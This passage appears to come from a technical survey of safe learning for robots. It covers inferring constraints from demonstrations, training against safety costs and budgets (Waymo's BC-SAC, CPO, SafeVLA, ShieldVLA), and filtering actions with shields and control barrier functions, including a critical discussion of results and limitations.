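The comparison also includes SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores safety. Each cell of the table shows the average safety cost of a run, followed by the task reward. The table omits ICRL because its safety cost was higher than SafeQIL's on every task.

| Task | Human | SAC | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | SafeQIL |
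|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching goals | 0 / 11.4 | 49.2 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 44.8 / 7.2 | 34.2 / 5.3 |
| Driving in circles | 0 / 24.3 | 392.2 / 58.8 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 34.0 / 11.9 | 29.3 / 27.1 |
| Pressing buttons | 0 / 14.1 | 299.3 / 19.5 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 98.2 / 0.1 | 70.1 / −3.8 |
| Pushing an object | 0 / 7.5 | 245.4 / 1.5 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 88.0 / 0.8 | 57.2 / −0.6 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 93% compared with SAC. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three tasks, but its reward was far worse on two of them. SafeQIL's reward was also negative on those two tasks, so it may seem safe partly because the robot accomplishes little. The results for pressing buttons varied so much between the three training runs that the difference between SafeQIL and SAC-GAIL could easily be due to chance.

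The humans completed all four tasks without any safety cost, and no algorithm came close to that on every task. Unlike Counterfactual KKT, SafeQIL also has to control the robot while it learns, so it can cause harm during training.

### When the expert had another reason

An operator may avoid the packing area because she doesn't know the shortcut through it, or because her trainer always went around. More recordings of the same habit strengthen the false inference that the area is off limits. Demonstrations of other tasks help if some of them lead through the area. Recordings of operators who learned the job elsewhere also help.

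The controls can produce false constraints too. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies competent demonstrators limited by their interface, such as a joystick they have to switch between modes. If each mode moves a robot arm along only one axis, no recording contains a diagonal movement. Diagonal movements would save time, so a constraint learner may conclude that they are forbidden.

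Even small departures from optimal behaviour can shift the inferred boundary. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave the learner the form of the constraint, a limit on how far backwards a robot could move, and had it estimate the limit from a single demonstration. For HalfCheetah, it estimated −2.98 when the true limit was −3. For a four-legged robot whose demonstration fitted the KKT conditions less well, it estimated −2.05, which wrongly ruled out almost a third of the permitted distance.

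Overly cautious demonstrations can also teach the robot false prohibitions. If operators always stay 3 m away from people, the robot may infer that it must do so too, and then it can't pass anyone in a 2.5 m aisle. A false prohibition can also cause an injury. Suppose operators never drive on a marked walkway, even when it is empty. If someone steps out in front of the robot and swerving onto the empty walkway is the only way to miss them, a robot that treats the walkway as strictly forbidden will hit them.

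### When the reward is wrong

The same demonstrations can fit many combinations of rewards and constraints, so these methods generally assume that the reward is known, according to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the designer's reward counts only time but operators also avoid a bumpy floor because it shakes the boxes, the floor looks forbidden.

Zhang and colleagues tested how an inaccurate reward affects violations by replacing the true reward with a neural network's approximation. Violations increased in all five environments, rising from 15.3 to 89.4 per 1,000 steps for the four-legged robot with the joint limit. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well as its value reduced that rate to 67.0, but required access to the true reward.

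Kim and colleagues discuss an alternative that needs no reward. It treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the robot use only mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours. They object that this restriction may make the robot do very badly on a new task.

Even with a correct reward, the inferred constraint doesn't show how harmful a violation would be. If every available route violates an inferred constraint, the robot has no basis for choosing the least harmful one.

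### Hazards that no reward points toward

If the yard in the earlier example is dangerous, the likelihood method misses it. Hardly anyone would take a route that loses 3 points, so its absence from ten recordings is unsurprising. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm had the same problem in a simulated grid. It never identified one forbidden action, a diagonal move up and to the left, which led away from the goal at the bottom right.

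Such a gap is harmless until the robot's task changes. Suppose no delivery has required driving past the open edge of a loading dock, and then the warehouse starts using a storeroom on the other side. The shortest route now leads over the edge, and nothing in the old demonstrations rules it out.

More varied tasks reduce this risk, but complete coverage is unrealistic. Kim and colleagues prove that they can identify a constraint exactly if they have as many distinct optimal experts as there are combinations of state and action, which is 648 for a nine-by-nine grid with eight directions of movement. They consider this goal too ambitious and also prove a weaker guarantee. If the robot learns from enough tasks, and these and the new tasks are drawn at random from the same source, it will on average be nearly as safe as the expert on new tasks. It could still make a dangerous error on a rare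 task, because the guarantee covers only the average.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses demonstrations more efficiently by choosing starting points and goals for which the expert's route should reduce uncertainty about the constraint. An engineer could use this method to request a demonstration drive to the storeroom before the first delivery. It works for fixed hazards like the dock, but not for a person who steps out from behind a shelf.

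The score by Qadri and colleagues, for example, fails for that hazard. If neither the operator's recordings nor the robot's training runs include a person stepping out, both visit frequencies are zero and the score is undefined. If an engineer added such people to the simulator, the robot would visit states with a person ahead, but the operator's recordings would still contain none. The best classifier would therefore forbid all of these states, including those in which the robot has already stopped, so the inferred constraint would give the robot no reason to brake rather than drive on.

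## Training against a written safety cost

Engineers can often write down a hazard that a robot could not infer from demonstrations. For example, they can assign a cost of 1 to every contact with a person, which the robot avoids by braking in time when someone steps out from behind a shelf. The robot can learn which actions lead to contact through trial and error in a simulator, so no operator has to demonstrate the emergency.

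### Waymo's mixture of imitation and penalties

In 2022, researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo combined a cost of this kind with imitation. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving policy called BC-SAC to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward when the policy $\pi$ drives in a simulator, discounted by a further factor of $\gamma$ at each later step. The second term is behaviour cloning, which is high when the policy gives a high probability to the actions that human drivers took in the recordings $D$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, but only the reward guides it if it drifts into a situation that no human recorded.

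The reward consists of two penalties. Let $d$ be the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and let $e$ be how far the car is inside the edge of the road, with negative values when it has left the road. Then

$$R = \min(d - 1,\ 0) \;+\; \min\big(\max(e - 1,\ -2),\ 0\big)$$

Lu and colleagues tested a safety cost under which a car 40 cm from a parked van loses 0.6 points at every step, and one a metre off the road loses 2. Both penalties begin a metre before any harm occurs. In their tests, this led to fewer failures than a flat penalty of 1 for each collision or departure from the road. But a car touching another vehicle loses 1 point per step at any speed, so the formula doesn't distinguish a scrape from a fatal crash.

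The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and were cut into ten-second segments. To find the difficult segments, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which ones would result in a collision or near miss for another Waymo planner. Its training data included 5,600 segments that people had labelled as dangerous. The table shows the percentage of test segments in which each policy collided or left the road, after training on the most difficult 10% of segments. MGAIL is an imitation method that trains policies in the simulator, and SAC is reinforcement learning with the penalties alone.

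| Policy | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1%, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods. In one scenario, MGAIL hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while BC-SAC left enough room. On the full test set, which came from separate recordings, BC-SAC did slightly worse than MGAIL. The penalties therefore helped most where demonstrations were scarce. BC-SAC also covered less distance because nothing in the reward encouraged progress. Adding a small reward for progress largely fixed this without making the policy much less safe.

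Imitation was still necessary, because SAC without it swerved and braked abruptly. In one scenario, SAC slowed down in the middle of a junction and another car hit it from behind. The written penalties left out traffic rules, so BC-SAC could learn them only from the human drivers, and BC-SAC had at least one collision after running a red light.

Other road users in these tests repeated their recorded movements and could not react. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each policy. In 15 of BC-SAC's and six of MGAIL's, a replayed road user ran into the car after the car had departed from the recording. Some of BC-SAC's remaining failures may therefore be due more to the simulator than to the policy.

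### Penalties for simulated traffic

*Apollo World* (2026), a simulator from the Chinese company Baidu, replaces recorded road users with learned ones that respond to the car. Baidu's robotaxi software collided in 7.7% of ordinary scenes when the traffic was replayed, but in 1.1% when the traffic could react.

Reactive traffic can also make a policy look safer than it is, because cautious simulated drivers will make room for a car that drives badly. In a set of dense traffic scenes, the simulated road users collided with the car in 2.1% of cases at their most cautious setting and 15.6% at their most aggressive. A simulator's collision rate therefore depends heavily on how its road users are set to behave.

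Baidu trained these road users in three stages. They first learned to copy recorded movements, then to stay close to the recordings while responding to their own earlier movements. Finally, they went through reinforcement learning, with penalties of 10 for a collision or for crossing a hard boundary, 2 for getting too close to someone, and smaller penalties for driving too slowly or departing from the recording.

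| After training stage | All collisions | Collisions with the robotaxi | Average position error over four seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation | 1.60% | 0.34% | 0.79 m |
| Imitation with practice | 1.51% | 0.32% | 0.74 m |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.60% | 0.07% | 0.78 m |

Practice made the movements more accurate but barely reduced collisions. The penalties cut collisions by more than half but made the movements slightly less accurate. These results are for the simulated traffic, not the policy that drives Baidu's robotaxis, but they fit the pattern at Waymo. Copying people well does not by itself teach a policy how much worse a collision is than a small deviation.

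### A budget instead of a fixed penalty

Baidu's engineers had to decide that a collision is five times as bad as getting too close. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces that choice with a budget for harm:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected reward per run, $J_c$ is the expected safety cost per run, and $b$ is the budget. There can be several costs, each with its own budget.

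Mathematicians had studied such problems for decades, but mostly for small systems with known dynamics. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced the first general method for neural network policies designed to keep them near the budget throughout training, and tested it on simulated walking robots. They had in mind cases such as an industrial arm learning a new task in a factory, where a bad experiment could injure someone nearby.

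Their method, CPO, uses runs of the current policy to estimate how a small change to it would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the budget. The estimates are reliable only for policies similar to the current one, so CPO also limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies to a small number $\delta$. Under these conditions, Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost satisfies

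$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost.

The bound is too loose to be reassuring for rare harm. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the second term is 14. If the budget is 0.001 contacts with people per run, the bound guarantees only that the average is at most about 14 contacts per run. Violations in practice can be far smaller than this worst case. However, the proof also assumes that CPO estimates the costs without error, and accurate estimation is hardest when the costly events are rare.

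### How the multiplier sets the penalty

Many later methods use a simpler technique, the *Lagrange multiplier*. They subtract $\lambda$ times the safety cost from the reward and adjust $\lambda$ during training. (This $\lambda$ is a penalty and has nothing to do with the weight on imitation in BC-SAC.) The procedure repeats four steps:

1. The robot carries out a batch of runs with its current policy.
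2. The computer measures the average safety cost $J_c$ of these runs.
3. It updates the multiplier to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - b))$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.
4. It adjusts the policy to increase $(J_r - \lambda J_c)/(1+\lambda)$.

The penalty rises while the robot's safety cost exceeds its budget. Once the cost is below the budget, the penalty falls and training puts more weight on reward. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the policy updates from getting too large when the penalty is high.

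*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) used this procedure to train a vision-language-action model. In one task, $\lambda$ started at 0.001, $\alpha$ was 0.035, and the budget was 2.32. If the robot's average cost is 11.6, the first update raises $\lambda$ by 0.035 × (11.6 − 2.32), or about 0.32. A violation is then worthwhile only if it gains the robot about a third of a point of reward. The cost usually fell below the budget within the first million of 15 million training steps.

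The multiplier means the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, but it rises only after the robot has caused too much harm. Unlike CPO, this method also has no bound on how far the robot may exceed the budget during training.

### SafeVLA

SafeVLA's starting point was SPOC, a model that had learned household tasks by imitation in a simulator. The robot had to find an object somewhere in a home, pick up an object in front of it, or do both. Zhang and colleagues drew on 150,000 simulated indoor scenes and 800,000 objects, and wrote rules for five kinds of hazard:

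- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but no longer sees
- damaging fragile things near the target
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

Each violation added 1 to the safety cost. The budget was 20% of the safety cost of a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows the success rate on each task, followed by the average safety cost per run.

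| Training | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| Then reward only | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| Then reward with a fixed penalty | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| Then reward with a budget (SafeVLA) | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

On the combined task, training for reward alone made the robot four times as successful but tripled its safety cost. SafeVLA was slightly more successful still, and its total cost over the three tasks was 84% lower. It also did better than the fixed penalty on every task. Zhang and colleagues tried several other fixed penalties, but none that met the same budget achieved as high a success rate.

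On the combined task, SafeVLA's average safety cost was 8.1, still close to the limit of about 8.7, which is 20% of the earlier cost. Training with a limit like this doesn't reward the robot for being safer than required.

The total cost also doesn't show which hazards the robot learned to avoid. In a separate breakdown, the cost from corners fell from 7.79 per run with reward-only training to 0.54 with SafeVLA, while the cost from touching dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. Such contacts were rare, so the increase may be due to chance. But because every violation has a cost of 1, training does little to prevent such an increase. Corners and blind spots made up 96% of the original cost, and a robot can meet its budget by avoiding those alone. Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs for simplicity and say that weighting violations by severity is crucial for real-world use.

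Like demonstrations, the training scenes have to include the hazard. When the researchers used simple one-room scenes without the five hazards, the average safety cost on the first task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and success fell to 64.5%. They also had the language model GPT-4 suggest five new kinds of violation, and SafeVLA reduced these too, from 11.1 per run to 0.5. However, the original rules already covered at least 95% of the violations of each new kind, so this result is weak evidence about hazards that nobody thought of.

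Zhang and colleagues also ran the pick-up policy on a real two-armed robot, where it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. This test showed that the behaviour can transfer, but it did not measure how often the behaviour fails.

### ShieldVLA

A multiplier applies the same penalty everywhere, whether the robot is alone in an empty aisle or a metre from a person. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that this makes a robot too timid in safe places and still lets it break rules in dangerous ones. Their method instead learns where safety is at stake. It trains a neural network to estimate

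$$Q^s(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^s(s',a')\big]\Big\}$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the present safety margin, which is negative during a violation, and $s'$ is the next state. With $\gamma$ close to 1, $Q^s$ is roughly the smallest margin the robot will have if it takes action $a$ and then does its best to stay safe. It is a learned version of the safety value function $V$, and the states where it is negative for every action make up the backward reachable tube.

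ShieldVLA then trains the policy to increase only the reward in states where $Q^s$ is above a small threshold, and only $Q^s$ in all other states. A multiplier still sets the strength of the safety training, but it has no effect in states that the network predicts are safe.

Training also requires a value for the margin $\ell$, which is difficult to measure from camera images. Tayal and Nambi had a vision-language model rate each image on several questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. They combined the ratings using hand-set weights and calibrated the result against one label per run, which recorded whether anything unsafe had happened, so they didn't need labels for individual moments.

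The method was tested on five simulated tasks. A run counted as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. Each cell in the table shows the success rate, followed by the average safety cost.

| Task | Before safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steering a simple car around obstacles | 8% / 45.7 | 22% / 2.7 | 32% / 1.3 |
| Driving a small wheeled robot to a coloured ball | 30% / 22.2 | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.9 |
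| Finding something in SafeVLA's simulated homes | 45% / 13.2 | 59% / 1.8 | 68% / 1.4 |
| Fetching something in these homes | 15% / 14.1 | 34% / 9.0 | 49% / 5.5 |
| Reaching past a cylinder with a robot arm | 10% / 45.0 | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.5 |

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA's safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, but the reductions in their results for individual tasks range from 21% to 74% and average 47%. ShieldVLA was both safer and more successful on every task.

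Switching between two kinds of training explains only part of this. On the wheeled robot, the researchers also tested the learned $Q^s$ as a penalty in every state, without switching. This gave a safety cost of 7.8, far below SafeVLA's 14.6. Switching reduced the cost only to 6.9, but it raised success from 33% to 54%. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from using a signal that accounts for future danger, while most of the gain in success seems to come from not penalizing the robot in safe states.

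The ratings are a weak point. Tayal and Nambi tested them on difficult images from before a collision, and the best version rated an unsafe image worse than a safe one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the ratings with a plain signal for whether a collision was happening, the wheeled robot's cost fell further, from 6.9 to 2.8, but its success rate dropped to 31%. On that task, the detailed ratings therefore made the robot more useful than the collision signal did, but didn't make it safer.

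ShieldVLA also cannot learn the edge of the safe region in places the robot has not been. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that if unsafe events are very rare, the switching threshold effectively has to be tuned by hand.

### Catastrophes that fit within the budget

Suppose a warehouse robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance per run of seriously injuring someone, and the designer gives an injury a cost of 1,000. Injuries then add only 0.01 to the average cost per run. If scuffed boxes cost 1 each, preventing one scuff in every 100 runs reduces the average as much as preventing all the injuries. With SafeVLA's budget of 2.32, a robot that did no other damage could injure someone about once every 431 runs and still satisfy the constraint.

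A separate, smaller budget for injuries would stop the robot from trading them against scuffs, but it can only work if injuries show up in the training runs. A batch of 1,000 runs has only a 1% chance of containing an injury. In the other 99% of batches, the measured cost of injuries is zero, so the multiplier doesn't rise and the policy gets no signal to change. If one injury does occur, the batch average jumps by 1, which is 100 times the true value. The robot may then become much too cautious until enough batches without an injury bring the multiplier back down.

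Longer training helps, but it can still easily miss such an injury. SafeVLA's 15 million steps on a single task amount to 25,000 runs if each lasts 600 steps, the longest that Tayal and Nambi allow on this benchmark. The probability that at least one of these runs includes such an injury is 22%.

One could limit the probability of a very costly run instead of the average cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that counting such runs becomes unreliable when they are rare, and so does estimating CVaR, the average over the worst cases. Their method, Canary, uses an inequality that holds for any distribution of the total cost $C$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

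$$P(C \ge \ell) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2}$$

where $\ell$ is now the highest acceptable cost of a run. If scuffs cost 2 points per run on average with a variance of 1, the probability of a run costing 12 or more is at most 1/101, or about 1%. The mean and variance use every run in the batch, so the estimate is much steadier than a count of the few bad ones. In tests on three simulated environments, Canary was the only method that reliably kept the probability of a costly run below its limit.

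This works well if many small costs give warning of a large one. Tangri and Calliess claim stability only where costs are frequent. In the example, no small costs give warning of the injury. The injury adds about 10 to the true variance, but 99% of batches of 1,000 runs contain no injury. In those batches the estimated variance stays at about 1, so the computer puts a variance that is too low into a correct inequality.

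Engineers can help the robot learn to avoid the hazard by making it common in training, as Waymo did with difficult segments. If a person steps out in every tenth simulated run, the robot gets thousands of chances to learn to brake. Engineers then have to correct for the artificial frequency when estimating real risk.

### What the designer must know and afford

None of these methods needs an expert who can handle the emergency. SPOC succeeded in only 14% of runs on SafeVLA's combined task, and reinforcement learning raised this to 64% while lowering the safety cost. In a simulator, the robot can also explore situations that a careful operator's demonstrations leave out. BC-SAC, SafeVLA and ShieldVLA still used demonstrations to teach ordinary behaviour that would be tedious to describe with rewards.

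However, the designer has to write the cost correctly. If it counts contact with people but not with the ladder someone is standing on, it gives the robot no incentive to avoid the ladder. Inverse constraint learning could infer the missing rule from operators who drive around ladders, but any gap in their behaviour would also affect the inferred cost.

The violations during training also have to be tolerable. If SafeVLA's robot made 25,000 training runs on the first task at its final average safety cost of 1.9 per run, the total would be about 46,000. The actual total would be higher because the robot was less careful at the start. Those violations are harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable in a real home. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves them into a learned video model, which predicts the results of the robot's actions and how unsafe they would be. The robot can then make its mistakes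 in predicted scenes, but what it learns about accidents depends on how accurately the model predicts them.

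## Checking each action before the robot moves

Even a policy that met its safety budget in training can choose an unsafe action in a real aisle. A safety filter can replace such an action before the robot carries it out, using only the proposed action and the robot's current state.

### Shields

A *shield* is a filter that engineers derive from a formal rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the robot never enters an occupied cell". They also need an abstract model, which lists a limited number of states and everything the robot and its surroundings can do in each. A computer then analyzes safety as a game, which the robot wins if it can obey the rule forever, even when the surroundings respond to each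 of its actions in the worst possible way.

Suppose the aisle is a row of cells. The robot moves zero, one or two cells per turn and can change its speed by only one cell per turn. After each move, a person ahead may stay put or walk one cell towards the robot, but not into it. The computer first marks the states in which the robot must break the rule. For example, a robot at speed 2 with no free cell between it and the person can only slow to speed 1, so it will still enter the person's cell. The computer then marks every state from which the person's moves can force the robot into a marked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The marked states are a discrete version of the backward reachable tube.

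The shield allows an action if no response by the person can lead to a marked state. In this game, moving at speed 2 requires at least four free cells. With three, the robot would use two, the person could take the last one, and the robot couldn't stop. If the person couldn't move, three cells would be enough.

The shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions in advance or correct a forbidden action after the policy chooses it. Its guarantee holds for any policy, even a random one, but only if the model includes everything that can happen. For example, a gap of four cells between the robot and a person is too small if the person can run two cells per turn. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of variables, and ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states.

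### Control barrier functions

For continuous motion, engineers often use a *control barrier function* $h$, which is zero or positive in a safe region and negative outside it. The filter accepts a command $u$ in state $x$ if

$$\dot h(x,u) \;\ge\; -\kappa\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe region, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge, where $h = 0$, it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts inside the region stays there. If the policy's command breaks the condition, the filter picks the closest one that satisfies it:

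$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\kappa\, h(x)$$

For many robots the condition is linear in $u$, and a computer can solve the problem in less than a millisecond.

The safety value function of the braking robot, $V = p - v^2/(2a)$, can serve as $h$. Let $u$ be the robot's acceleration, with negative values for braking, and let $a$ be its maximum deceleration of 2 m/s². The condition then becomes

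$$u \;\le\; a\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $\kappa$ = 1 per second, a robot moving at 2 m/s may keep its speed 3 m from an obstacle but may not accelerate. At 2 m it has to brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 1 m it has to brake fully. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever $h$ is not negative, so the filter always has at least one action it can allow inside the safe region.

A real controller updates its command only at intervals. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, therefore compare $h$ before and after one control step of length $\Delta t$:

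$$\frac{h(x_{\text{next}}) - h(x)}{\Delta t} \;\ge\; -\kappa\, h(x)$$

If a step lasts 0.1 s, the most permissive setting is $\kappa$ = 10 per second, which only requires $h$ to be non-negative after the step. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 0.2 m in one step and then needs 1 m to stop, so it may keep its speed only if the obstacle is at least 1.2 m away. At 1.15 m, the filter makes it brake at 0.48 m/s², and one step later it has to brake fully. Braking this late leaves no margin for error, so if the distance sensor reads 10 cm too high, the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s.

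A function that is merely positive away from the obstacle may not work. If $h$ is the distance $p$, the condition requires the speed to stay below $\kappa p$. With $\kappa$ = 2 per second, a robot that follows this limit has to brake at 4 m/s² when it is moving at 2 m/s, which is twice what it can do. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier of this kind on a simulated object moving along a line with limited acceleration. The object stayed within its limits in 99.95% of runs with $\kappa$ = 0.5 and in none with $\kappa$ = 3.

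The guarantee also holds only if $h$ changes as the model predicts. If a person steps out 0.8 m in front of a robot moving at 2 m/s, $h$ jumps to −0.2 m and no command can prevent the collision. To cover this case, the designer has to assume that someone is about to step out from every blind corner. If a person could appear half a metre ahead, the robot would have to slow to about 1.4 m/s before reaching the corner.

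### A constraint layer for a vision-language-action model

A robot arm on a cluttered table needs to find its obstacles before it can calculate a distance to them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, add a filter called AEGIS to an existing vision-language-action model without retraining it:

1. A separate vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one obstacle most likely to be in the way.
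2. An object detector finds this obstacle in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points in space.
3. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster, and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around it.
4. Another ellipsoid represents the gripper, and $h$ is the distance between the two.
5. If the model's action breaks the barrier condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies it.

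Distance alone can serve as the barrier here because AEGIS assumes that the gripper follows velocity commands immediately.

Hu and colleagues tested the filter on π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, in 1,600 simulated runs with everyday objects placed near the target or in the arm's path. A collision did not end a run, so a run with a collision could still succeed.

| Task set | Runs without collision, π0.5 | With AEGIS | Successful runs, π0.5 | With AEGIS |
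|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |

Avoiding collisions often helped with the task too, since obstacles that the arm knocked over could hide the target. On the long tasks, however, the filter lowered the success rate. Hu and colleagues observed that it can lift the arm to heights that are rare in the model's training data, where the model behaves erratically. A filter can therefore move the robot into unfamiliar states, as a copying mistake can.

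Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the software has identified the right obstacle and each ellipsoid encloses the whole object. Yet 31% of the runs with AEGIS included a collision. They attribute these collisions mostly to the software naming the wrong obstacle, misplacing it, or discarding so many points that it appears too small. This last error is hard to avoid because the software trims a fifth of the points by design. The barrier also covers only the gripper, so the arm's elbow can still hit something.

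### Where a cloned policy can finish its task

A policy can also fail without any obstacle, for instance by reaching past the object it should pick up. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, built a filter that estimates whether a cloned policy will complete its task from the present state. They score each state and action on three criteria: whether the camera has the object in view, whether the image resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small neural network combines the scores into a single number $h$. It changes their weights during the task, because the gripper inevitably hides the object as it closes. Another network estimates

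$$Q(s,a) = \min\big\{h(s,a),\ \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))\big\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ a discount factor. $Q$ is roughly the lowest score in the rest of the run if the policy $\pi$ stays in control. The backward reachable tube depends on the best control available, whereas this $Q$ depends on what one particular policy would do.

Training $Q$ requires examples of failure. To get them without damaging the robot, Ahmed and Begum took 100 photographs of the scene and turned them into a realistic simulation in about 20 minutes. They ran the policy in the simulation about 500 times per task, moving the objects and disturbing the actions, and about 40% of the runs failed.

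The real robot takes an action if $Q$ is at least zero. Otherwise, the filter repeatedly nudges the action in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest. This works only if $Q$ has a clear slope, so Ahmed and Begum limit how abruptly $Q$ can change and train it to peak at the demonstrated action. From 200 unsafe states, the correction succeeded 20% of the time without these two measures and every time with them.

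The policy had to pick up a sweet or move it to a bowl after the researchers had shifted objects by up to 5 cm and turned them by up to 30°. It succeeded in about 20% to 25% of runs without the filter, and in all 400 simulated runs and all 100 runs on a real arm with it. The figures without the filter are approximate, since the reported 25% of 50 real runs is not a whole number, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

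TAIL-Safe also did better than a check that measures doubt by how much several networks disagree, as EnsembleDAgger does. Disagreement was barely better than chance at detecting unsafe states, because the networks tended to choose the same wrong action.

Beyond 5 cm or 30°, $Q$ becomes unreliable. The simulation can also model contact too optimistically, and it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. A more basic limitation is that failure here means not finishing the task. If someone reaches between the gripper and the sweet, their hand may make the image look unfamiliar, but none of the three criteria directly measures the risk of hurting them.

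Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, build a safe region from the first two criteria alone, so their method needs no failed runs. In 50 runs on a real robot, their correction raised one policy's success rate from 60% to 87%. Their "execution guarantee" is only that the policy will reach its best attainable success rate, which may be well below 100%.

### Filters that learn from camera images

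AEGIS converts an image into shapes and distances before it applies a barrier. A *latent safety filter* instead learns the safety value from a compressed numerical representation of the camera images, so it can in principle cover hazards that are hard to describe geometrically, such as spills.

Most such filters learn a single definition of failure. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one that also takes an instruction such as "avoid the milk box". It uses π0.5's internal representation of the images and the instruction to estimate the worst safety margin that would follow a proposed action. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples alternatives and picks the one closest to the proposed action among those it rates as safe. Tabbara and colleagues tested it in 50 simulated scenes per task, along with a version given the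 exact positions of all objects.

| Result | No filter | Filter with exact positions | Filter with camera images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Runs with a collision, placing a block | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Blocks placed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Runs with a collision, wiping a table | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Dirt wiped away | 62% | 9% | 6% |

The filter reduced collisions but also kept the robot from doing much of its work. Almost half the runs had a collision even when the filter had exact positions, so poor vision cannot be the only cause. On the wiping task, separate filters for each obstacle lowered the collision rate to 18% when they had exact positions, so part of the difficulty there seems to be learning several definitions of failure at once.

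The filter distinguished between objects by name. In a separate test, the researchers steered the arm towards one object at a time. During block placing, the arm touched the object in 26% of runs when that object was forbidden and in 74% when it was permitted. With objects absent from the filter's training, these figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

During training, Tabbara and colleagues used exact distances from the simulator to define failure. They also tested whether a vision-language model could judge failures from images instead. The best of eleven models correctly labelled 95% of harmless scenes but only 56% of failures, and several others labelled nearly everything harmless. A filter trained on these labels would treat many failures as safe.

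### Demonstrating the boundary

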